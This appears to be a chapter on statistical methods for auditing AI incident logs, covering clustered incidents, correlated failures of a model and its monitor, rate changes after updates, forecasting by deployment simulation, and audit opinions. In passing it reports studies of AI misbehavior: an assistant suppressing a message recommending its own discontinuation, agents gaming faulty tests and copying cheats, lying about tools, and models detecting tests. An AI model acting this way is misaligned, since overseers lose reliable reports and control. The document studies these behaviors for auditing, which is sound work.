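When EU governments correct errors only down to the 2 percent limit, errors their auditors missed can put the accounts above it. In its 2015 guidance, the European Commission considers a program with €1 billion of spending and a projected error rate of 4 percent. After correcting €3 million of errors in the sample, the government may withdraw between €17 million and €37 million more. Withdrawing €17 million leaves an error rate of exactly 2 percent. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that correcting only to 2 percent left no safety margin for errors that national auditors had missed. Once it counted those errors, about half of the sets of accounts it had audited were above 2 percent.

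A correction based only on the sample would also leave the developer's monitor as unreliable as before. The developer would do better to repair the monitor, recount the whole quarter and publish the new total. The auditor should test that total on a fresh random sample, because the developer may have used the incidents from the first sample to repair the monitor.

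## When incidents come in clusters

The upper bound of 40,100 incidents depends mainly on four incidents found in the largest stratum. If the auditor randomly sampled single conversations from a fixed log, the bound is not too low even if all four came from one user, or from four users who copied the same trick from a forum. It may be too low if the auditor sampled whole users or days, counted messages from one conversation separately, or treats the result as a forecast, because four related incidents can then amount to only one piece of evidence.

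### What a random draw guarantees

Suppose a log holds 10 conversations, 4 of them incidents, and the auditor draws 3 at random. Of the 120 equally likely samples, 20 contain no incidents, so the chance of drawing no incidents is 1 in 6. That chance is the same whether the incidents involve four users or one, and whether they happened weeks apart or in the same minute.

The same counting works for a log of any size. If M of its N conversations are incidents, the chance that a random sample of n contains exactly i incidents is

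C(M, i) × C(N − M, n − i) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top line counts the samples with i incidents and the bottom counts all samples. This is the **hypergeometric distribution**, for which George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, collects confidence bounds and sample sizes. The only fact about the incidents in the formula is their number, M, so moving them between users or days changes nothing.

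In the largest stratum, N is 39.56 million and n is 18,000. If M is 20,000, the chance of finding four or fewer incidents is 5.2 percent, as calculated earlier, whether 20,000 users had one incident each or a single script produced them all. The earlier calculations multiplied chances together, as in 0.95^60, which assumes that the draws are independent. Random selection makes the draws independent even if the incidents are not.

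Brus, in *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, illustrates this by asking students whether two soil measurements taken 20 centimeters apart are correlated. Most say yes, but Brus replies that nobody can tell from two numbers, because a correlation requires a random process that generates many pairs. If that process is repeated random selection from one field, the pairs are uncorrelated, however patchy the soil is. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) traces the use of this reasoning in surveys to the 1934 paper in which Neyman also gave the rule for optimal allocation.

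### Drawing whole users or days

An auditor may prefer to read all of each sampled user's conversations, because the tenth is easier to judge after reading the first nine. Suppose, for simplicity, that every user in the largest stratum had 20 conversations. The auditor draws 900 of these users at random and reads all their conversations, which again makes 18,000.

The draws are now independent between users, but conversations from the same user tend to be alike. The **intra-class correlation**, ρ, measures how alike they are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are users. When incidents are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second conversation is an incident if another from the same user is. The design effect, the factor by which clustering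 inflates the variance, is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of conversations per user. With m at 20 and ρ at 0.3, it is 6.7, so the 18,000 conversations carry the information of about 2,700.

Reading more conversations per user would hardly help, because one user's conversations can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent conversations, or 3.3 here. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same limit for AI models that rate an item repeatedly. In one set of tests, ten ratings by the same model provided only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

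Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own incident rate, and advises against putting the reduced sample size into the usual exact formulas. The next table uses a beta-binomial model for the 900 users.

| | 18,000 single conversations | 900 users with 20 conversations each |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of independent conversations | 18,000 | 2,700 |
| Chance of no finds if the stratum has 20,000 incidents | 0.01% | 7% |
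| Chance of four or fewer finds if it has 20,000 | 5.2% | 35% |
| Upper limit for the stratum after four finds | 20,100 | 44,800 |

With whole users, the upper limit for this stratum alone would exceed the tolerable total for the entire log.

The auditor has to measure ρ, because it varies widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which people AI models name in their answers, using 120 prompts that four models answered five times each. With a ρ of 0.258, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering by prompt made almost no difference to votes from Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, because few prompts appeared more than once. In the invented log, 16,000 users accounted for the 20,000 reported incidents. If every user in the log had five conversations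 and 4,000 users had two incidents each, ρ would be about 0.1 and the design effect only 1.4.

When clusters differ in size, statisticians often use the average size for m. This is a poor approximation for AI accounts because some are thousands of times as active as others. Suppose 891 of the 900 users had 10 conversations each and the other nine ran scripts that had 1,010 each. The average is still 20, but about half of the conversations come from the nine scripts. Averaging over conversations instead of users gives a cluster size of 515 and a design effect of about 155.

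Sampling whole days can be just as misleading. IAASA warns that auditors cannot ordinarily use blocks of adjacent items as a sample, because neighboring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, caused half the quarter's incidents within three days. An auditor who drew two of the 91 days at random would miss all three days 93 percent of the time, and would estimate about half the true rate.

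### Counting messages and forecasting

Replies from the same conversation also form clusters, so an auditor who samples conversations but counts replies needs the same correction. The count also has to use one unit throughout. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. That is the rate users would experience.

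Clustering makes a forecast of next quarter's incident count less certain, even if the auditor has read the whole log. If the roughly 8,800 incidents projected for the largest stratum all had unrelated causes and conditions stayed the same, next quarter's count would typically differ from the long-run average by about 94. If they instead came from eight jailbreaks that worked 1,100 times each, and new jailbreaks appeared at random at the same average rate, the typical difference would be about 3,100. Brus accepts the use of effective sample sizes for questions like this, which are about the process that generates logs rather than one particular log.

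### Why AI incidents cluster

Errors in company accounts also cluster. IAASA notes that many may share a type of transaction, location, product line or time period. But a company's clerks make different mistakes, while a developer may have one model answering everyone, so a jailbreak that works for one person will probably work for the next person who pastes it. A customer's script can also repeat a bad request thousands of times before anyone notices. In the production records described earlier, ten accounts sent most of the requests.

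Conversations can also share instructions that make incidents more likely. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested 23 models on simulated office tasks in which they could act against people's wishes. In one task, an assistant could suppress a message recommending its own discontinuation. The researchers varied 12 features of the tasks across more than 600,000 runs. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, warning it against misbehavior, and telling it how independently to act.

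A business that builds an agent usually writes such instructions once and uses them in every run, so all the agent's runs share the added risk. But we cannot estimate ρ for real traffic from the study, because Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in their first tests and had to redesign them to produce some.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can pass failures on directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting agents again in each round. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It also received instructions not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example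 by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw a record containing an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw a record containing only honest work.

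In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. An incident that a developer's monitor blocks may therefore still spread if other agents can read the blocked work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbors' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. In networks where the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent at that point. Forty-four percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

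The 94 percent comes from experiments and does not show how often agents cheat in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

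The results do suggest how large a design effect could be. Suppose one in ten teams of 16 agents has an accepted cheat in its record, and agents cheat at Vaid's rates of 94 percent in those teams and 4 percent in the others. Then ρ is about 0.64 and the design effect is 10.7, so 1,600 runs from 100 whole teams give about as much information about the overall cheating rate as 150 independent runs. An auditor of agent logs therefore needs to know which agents could read each other's work.

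### When the model and its monitor fail together

Clustering also affects the checks on a model. The audit risk model multiplies the risks that the controls, the other checks and the sample will each miss a tolerable-sized error. PCAOB calls these "independent risks", but it defines each later risk on the condition that the earlier checks have failed. The risk for the other checks (AP) is the risk that they miss an error the controls have already missed, and the risk for the sample (TD) applies to errors that have escaped both. Multiplying risks defined this way is correct even if the checks are related, but using the rate at which each check misses errors in general is a mistake.

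Suppose the developer's monitor, a second AI model and the auditor's AI judge all fail to recognize dangerous requests disguised as fiction. In the next table, one in five tolerable-sized errors is of this kind. The average risks are the same as in the earlier example, where they multiplied to 5 percent.

| Chance of missing the error | Disguised requests (20% of cases) | Other causes (80% of cases) | Average |
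|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's controls | 100% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Other checks | 100% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Auditor's sample | 100% | 16.7% | 33% |
| All three | 100% | 0.8% | 21% |

The real risk is 21 percent, about four times the product of the averages, and nearly all of it comes from the shared blind spot.

The same thing happens with single incidents. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ both get an item wrong:

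p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the chance is 0.5 percent if the errors are independent and 5 percent if they overlap completely.

Strong AI judges can make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT, Claude and Grok models which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose a monitor misses 40 percent of incidents, a second model misses 25 percent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Both would miss the same 22 percent of incidents, compared with 10 percent if their errors were independent. If they found 20,000 incidents between them, the true total would be about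 25,600, but an estimate that assumed independence would be about 22,200.

A monitor with the same weights as the model it watches risks making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. But switching to another company's model may not help much. In tests of 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when they used another method to read the models' internal activity.

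A more capable judge can make a larger difference. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether judges preferred answers that a model had improved with user feedback. A small model judging its own answers was right 67.6 percent of the time, and a much stronger model was right 80.8 percent of the time. When a larger model wrote the answers, that model and the outside judge were each right about 54 percent of the time.

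Two checks can share a blind spot even when their measured correlation is low. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, errors concentrated among a few judges made majority votes less reliable, even though the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. A more direct test is to run the second check on incidents that the first is known to have missed. In the invented example, the auditor has 18 of these, from the two unflagged strata. If the developer's second check also misses most of them, the auditor should not count it as separate protection. The example audit avoids multiplying risks by giving no credit to the controls or other checks, but it still needs human reviewers who can recognize incidents that the monitor misses.

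### Sampling and reporting clustered incidents

The simplest way to handle clustering is to sample the smallest unit that reviewers can judge, as the invented audit does. If each user had five conversations, a random sample of 18,000 conversations from the largest stratum would include only about 16 pairs from the same user. Reviewers can still read a user's other conversations for context, as long as they count only the sampled one.

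For some harms, such as emotional dependence, the auditor has to sample whole users rather than individual conversations. The auditor then has to calculate the variance from each user's total number of incidents, in the way that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for test questions that come in groups. For rare incidents, the standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared user totals, divided by the number of conversations read. Four incidents among the 900 users would give a standard error of 1.1 per 10,000 conversations if each came from a different user, and 2.2 per 10,000 if all four came from the same user.

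This method is unreliable when few clusters contain incidents. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that cluster-based standard errors are too small with few clusters, and that pilot studies in medicine are usually too small to measure ρ precisely. In simulations of grouped test questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

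The auditor can avoid estimating ρ by counting affected users. If 4 of the 900 users had incidents, the upper limit is 9.15/900, or 102 per 10,000 users. When all users have the same number of conversations, the rate per conversation cannot be higher than this, whatever ρ is. But a limit of 102 is too high to show that the rate is within a tolerable rate of 10.

When auditors find an incident, they can also search related logs for more. IAASA suggests that auditors who notice a common feature among errors may identify every item that shares it and extend their procedures to those items. **Adaptive cluster sampling** uses this kind of search to estimate the incident rate. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) lists it among the complex designs that statisticians now understand as a kind of simple random sampling.

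Before drawing the sample, the auditor defines which conversations are linked, for example those that use the same jailbreak text. After finding an incident, the auditor looks for others linked to it, then for incidents linked to those, until no more turn up. Adding these to the sample as ordinary finds would inflate the estimate, because the search reached them through the first one. Instead, the auditor divides the size K of the whole cluster by the chance that the original sample would hit it at least once:

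K / (1 − e^(−Kn/N))

The faulty update discussed earlier, with 600 incidents and a 24 percent chance of appearing in the sample, counts as about 2,500 incidents. The search improves the estimate only slightly for a cluster of this size, but much more for larger ones. If a jailbreak caused 10,000 incidents, the typical sampling error in its estimated count would fall from about 4,700 to about 1,000. Confirming all 10,000 by hand would take 500 hours, so the auditor would probably need software to find the copies, and reviewers would read only some of them.

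The auditor should report the number of distinct causes beside the number of incidents. If one jailbreak caused 8,000 incidents, a single fix might prevent most of them from recurring, whereas 8,000 unrelated failures would suggest a broader weakness. The number of causes found is only a minimum, since the sample will miss most causes that produced few incidents. The incident count is still necessary because a developer might prefer to describe 8,000 dangerous replies as one problem, even though each contained instructions that could help someone cause injury.

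## When the incident rate changes during or after the audit

Readers of an incident rate usually want to know how often the system misbehaved last quarter and how often it will misbehave next quarter. A random sample of last quarter's log gives an estimate of that quarter's rate even if the rate changed every week, because the number of incidents in the log is now fixed. Using that estimate as a forecast also assumes that the system and its users will keep behaving as they did, which can stop being true within days.

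Financial auditors make a similar distinction. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of a company's internal controls, the auditor's opinion applies to a single date. If the company replaced a control before that date, the auditor does not have to test the old one for this opinion, provided the new one has run long enough to test. But an auditor who relies on a control when auditing a year's accounts needs evidence that it worked throughout the period of reliance. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise give one conclusion about the quarter and another about the version now in service.

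### A rise hidden by the quarterly average

In the invented audit, reviewers found four incidents among the 18,000 conversations sampled from the largest stratum. Suppose that all four occurred in the last 3 of the 13 weeks, after the developer updated its model at the end of week 10. For the next table, suppose also that traffic was steady and, in the last row, that incidents in the other two strata were spread evenly over the quarter.

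| | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–13 | Whole quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations read in the largest stratum | 13,850 | 4,150 | 18,000 |
| Incidents found there | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimated rate there, per 10,000 | 0 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Upper bound there, per 10,000 | 2.2 | 22.0 | 5.1 |
| Estimated rate in the whole log, per 10,000 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 7.2 |

The estimate for the quarter is still 28,800 incidents, and the reported rate still narrowly fails. But the 7.2 per 10,000 is an average across two versions of the model. The old version's estimated rate matches the reported 5, while the new version's is well above the tolerable 10. If the new version continues at this rate, it will cause about 58,000 incidents next quarter, twice as many as this quarter.

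If the rate in the stratum had been constant, all four incidents would have fallen in the last three weeks by chance only 0.3 percent of the time (3/13 to the fourth power). That figure applies if the auditor chose those weeks because of the update. An auditor who noticed the cluster first and then looked for an explanation should instead use 2.6 percent, the chance that four randomly timed incidents fall within some run of three consecutive weeks. The auditor should therefore get the developer's release dates before reading any conversations.

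Four incidents are also too few to measure the new rate well. At a 5 percent risk of error, the lower limit for the new version is about 8 per 10,000 across the whole log, so the auditor cannot be sure that the new rate exceeds 10 per 10,000. The auditor also cannot conclude from the dates that the update caused the change, since someone may have posted a new jailbreak in the same week.

### Testing before the period ends

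Under AS 2315, auditors should ideally select from the entire period, which would have brought the last three weeks into the sample. Financial auditors often do some testing before the period ends, at an interim date. PCAOB's *AS 2301* allows this but warns that it increases the risk of missing an error in the year-end figures, and that the risk grows with the length of the remaining period. The auditor has to compare the later figures with the interim ones, investigate anything unusual, and perform procedures on the remaining period. An auditor who finds unexpected errors should change those procedures, for example by repeating the interim tests at the end of the period.

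If the hypothetical auditor had stopped reading after week 10 and applied the results to the whole quarter, it would have found no incidents in the largest stratum. The upper bound for the log would then have been about 28,600 incidents, or 7.1 per 10,000, and the report would have passed easily.

Comparing later figures with earlier ones would not have helped, because the developer's monitor missed all four incidents, so its weekly counts could have stayed flat. A small extra sample would probably have failed too. The auditor would have had a 62 percent chance of finding no incidents in 500 conversations from the last three weeks.

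The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether management has an incentive to misstate the figures between the interim date and the end of the period. A developer that knows the auditor will stop sampling in week 10 can postpone a risky update until week 11. The PCAOB's general remedy is to make audits less predictable, including through unannounced procedures and changes in timing from year to year. Sampling at random from the whole quarter has much the same effect, because the developer cannot know which days' logs the auditor will read.

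### Why software controls need less testing than models

Auditors test automated controls lightly because software usually does the same thing every time. The PCAOB allows one version of this approach, which it calls "benchmarking", because fully automated controls generally do not fail because of human error. If the company has effective controls over program changes, and the auditor verifies that a program has not changed since its last test, the auditor may conclude without repeating the test that the program still works. A report showing when the company compiled its programs can serve as evidence that they have not changed.

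Testing a case once makes sense for a program that calculates interest, because if it is right for one loan in March, it will be right for an identical loan in June. But a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request in the morning and answer the same request in the afternoon. Even a hundred tests of a prompt cannot rule out a rare failure.

PCAOB's own conditions for benchmarking also exclude most AI systems, because benchmarking suits applications that change little from period to period. An automated control may also depend on related data, such as the table of rates that an interest program uses. A chatbot similarly depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. PCAOB also warns that a control can stop working when the business changes, as when a program designed for positive amounts starts receiving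 negative ones. A safety filter exposed only to last year's jailbreaks can likewise fail on new ones.

Behavior can change even when the model does not. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it added a system prompt instruction that limited final replies to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25 (InfoQ, 2026). Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests later showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

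A sample spread over a quarter can miss such a short episode. Only about 790 of the 18,000 conversations in the largest stratum would come from any four-day period. Even if the incident rate in that stratum rose to 9.6 per 10,000 during those days, the auditor would have a 47 percent chance of finding none of the incidents.

Faults in the computers that run a model can also cause bursts. Anthropic had three such faults in August and early September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the postmortem, in which the company attributes the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone" and denies ever reducing quality because of demand. One bug sent requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer memory. By Anthropic's account, it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the bug worse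 on 29 August, and it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The share of affected requests rose twentyfold in less than four weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. During this period, about 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice on Anthropic's status page, reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes and deployed fixes. The incident shows that a log sorted only by model name can combine very different systems. These were failures of quality, however, and the figures do not show whether unsafe replies became more common.

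When auditors test a control, *ISA 330*, the international standard on responding to assessed risks, requires them to find out how the company applied it at relevant times during the audit period, how consistently, and by what means. An auditor of an AI system therefore needs a dated record of every change to the model, system prompt, safety filters, servers and monitor.

### Forecasting a new model's rate

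A new model's incident rate may differ from the last one's, so the developer can try to estimate it before release. OpenAI does this with **deployment simulation**. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader labels the replies, and the share it labels as misbehavior is the forecast. After release, staff apply the same grader to real traffic to check the forecast.

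Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 categories on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

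OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Across the three forecast models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time.

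Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two. The next table shows these five and one striking success, in rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times |
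| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 times |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times |

All five bad forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for an auditor. In the invented audit, the tolerable rate is twice the reported one, so an auditor who accepted such forecasts as evidence would have approved five figures that were off by more than that. But the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's rate.

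The alternative mentioned earlier, assuming no change from GPT-5.2, scored at least as well as the simulation over all 20 categories. But the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, so it is most useful as a warning of large changes. It would also have revealed calculator hacking, the only new kind of misbehavior the team knew of in this traffic, before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

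Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations to find the source of the errors. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. As with Anthropic's servers, the surrounding software mattered as well as the model.

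A simulation would also mislead if the model recognized it as a test and behaved better. The team had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or a test. It labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 percent of conventional tests. Its private reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of simulated ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations in this comparison, and a new model might detect that another model had written the earlier replies.

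Agents are harder to simulate because their actions affect files and websites. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. When the imitator had only basic information, a second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services, this rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

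A forecast that is accurate on release day could soon be out of date. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the three earlier models and found that the rate typically changed more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly change comes from updates to system prompts and other settings rather than from users. The published GPT-5.4 rates cover only the second and third weeks after release, so an auditor should not treat them as rates for a whole quarter.

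The auditor in the hypothetical example could use the same method to investigate the rise after week 10, by having both versions of the model answer the same sample of earlier conversations. A higher incident rate for the new version would suggest that the update caused the rise. Equal rates would suggest that the cause was a change in what users asked or in the software around the model.

### Failures that the log happens not to contain

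A log holds only one of the many replies that the model could have written to each prompt. This hardly affects the overall rate. If the developer could rerun the whole quarter, and incidents were independent, the total of about 28,800 would typically change by only about 170. But it matters a great deal for the rarest failures. A failure with a chance of 1 in 100 million per conversation has about a 67 percent chance of not appearing in a log of 40 million conversations, so an auditor who read them all would probably not find it. With ten times as much traffic, it would almost certainly happen at least once.

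In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. They first generated one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the requests. They then generated 10,000 replies per request with the usual randomness. Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 percent.

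Even a 1 in 10,000 chance that any given reply is harmful can matter. If a customer's script sends a prompt 10,000 times, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one harmful reply.

Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use **importance sampling**. They generate replies from a model steered toward harmful output, as described earlier, and correct for the steering:

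estimated probability = (1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful replies

Here k is the number of replies generated, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write reply x, and q(x) is the probability that the steered model would. If the steered model is 500 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/500 of a find. The auditor's weights for unequally sampled conversations work the same way. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

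The results depend heavily on wording. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent in the worst rewrite. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to real use, where people phrase things in many ways. It would be better to draw prompts at random from the log and estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each, which would account for both the variety of prompts and the randomness of replies.

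Nobody has yet shown that this method works for a large commercial chatbot. Angell and colleagues tested small models on single questions, without the private reasoning that newer models use, and relied on automated judges. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so the developer would have to run it under the auditor's supervision.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare harmful replies without altering the model. They pause it partway through many replies, copy those that seem to be heading toward harm, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the estimate is correct on average even if the guesses about where replies are heading are poor. They note that direct sampling might take a million replies to estimate a probability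 of 1 in 100,000 reliably. If the auditor later changes the definition of harm, the same replies can still give an unbiased estimate. But they choose which replies to copy using the model's internal activity, which an outsider cannot normally see.

### Strata for versions and weeks

The simplest precaution is to divide the log by model version and by week before drawing the sample. "Version" should cover everything that affects replies, including the system prompt, filters and server type. If the auditor samples each week in proportion to its traffic, no week can be missed by chance, and the estimate for the quarter is at least about as precise as it would be without dividing the log.

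Reaching a separate conclusion about each version requires much more reading, because the sample size needed hardly depends on how many conversations the version handled. To test the new version as strictly as the whole quarter, the auditor would need 18,000 conversations from the largest stratum in weeks 11 to 13 alone, about 13,850 more than the sample contains. Reading the additional conversations would take almost 700 hours. Testing each of the 13 weeks this strictly would take 11,700 hours. It is more practical to reserve separate conclusions for major releases and use the weekly results only to look for signs of trouble.

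The auditor can also read more conversations just after a release. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 conversations from the largest stratum in the first week, and the auditor investigates if they find two or more incidents. This rule would trigger an investigation 78 percent of the time at a rate of 9.6 per 10,000, but only 12 percent of the time at the planning rate of 2 per 10,000.

### Continuous sampling and expiry conditions

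An auditor who reads some conversations every week needs a method that allows repeated looks at the results. The betting method described earlier allows this, but it can mislead an auditor who reads the log in date order. In the invented audit, the bet against a rate of 5.06 per 10,000 in the largest stratum would have grown from $1 to $20 in week 8, after about 9,800 harmless conversations. The auditor could then have correctly rejected the claim that the rate had been at least that high in every week so far. But accepting the quarterly report at that point would have been a mistake, because the update was still to come.

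To detect a rise, the auditor can bet in the other direction and start again with $1 after each release. The claim to bet against is now that the rate in the largest stratum is no higher than the planning rate of 2 per 10,000, and the auditor sets the stakes as if it had risen to 10. Each incident multiplies the money by 5, and each harmless conversation multiplies it by 0.9992. After four incidents and about 4,150 harmless conversations, the auditor has

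5⁴ × 0.9992^4,150 ≈ $22

which is enough to reject the claim at a 5 percent risk. Without the fresh start, ten weeks of harmless conversations would have reduced the original dollar to almost nothing, and the four incidents would have brought it back to only a small fraction of a cent.

At the audit's normal pace of about 1,400 conversations a week from this stratum, detecting a rise to 9.6 per 10,000 would take about three weeks on average. Each new start brings another 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With four releases in a quarter, the auditor could keep the combined risk at 5 percent by requiring $80 each time, but real increases would then take longer to detect.

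Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds. They would combine periodic in-depth audits with reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and with continuous automated monitoring. In the invented audit, the conclusion about the past quarter would not expire when the developer changed its system. Any statement about the current version could expire at the earliest of these events:

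- a change to the model, system prompt, safety filters or servers
- a change to the monitor or its flagging threshold
- a bet that reaches its limit
- the end of the next quarter.

Automated monitoring alone would be too weak a trigger, because the monitor missed all four incidents that revealed the rise. If a developer changes something every few days, a statement that expires with each change will rarely be in force. Exempting changes that seem minor would be risky, because Anthropic's word limit also seemed harmless after weeks of testing, before it proved harmful. For a developer that makes changes this often, a weekly random sample is more useful than a forecast that keeps expiring.

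## Writing the opinion and stating what it does not cover

The audit ends with a signed opinion. Many people will rely on its conclusion without reading the details, so the wording must make clear what the auditor checked and what they took on trust. Auditors' signed opinions on similar figures from social media companies show how much an opinion can leave out.

### What EY signed for Meta

The closest precedent dates from May 2022, when the accounting firm EY examined figures Meta had published about Facebook and Instagram for the last quarter of 2021. One of them, prevalence, is the estimated share of content views that showed material breaking the company's rules. For hate speech it was 0.02 to 0.03 percent, or 2 to 3 views in 10,000, about as rare as the incidents in the invented example.

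EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*. The opinion covers management's claims that Meta had suitable controls over how it prepared the figures and that it had calculated them according to its own criteria. EY found both claims "fairly stated, in all material respects", but gave no assurance on Meta's policies or on its "identifying, labeling, or actioning of violating content".

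EY also gave no opinion on the appendix in which Meta explains how it estimates prevalence, so readers have to rely on Meta's own account of its method. According to the appendix, Meta samples views, has at least two people label each one, and uses a third to settle disagreements. The samples come from parts of the services that account for more than 90 percent of views, and they do not cover every language.

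The controls mostly concern how data is moved and added up. Meta says in its summary of them that it calculates each figure at least twice, using separate programs, and investigates any difference of more than 0.1 percent. The summary lists no control that tests whether the labels are right.

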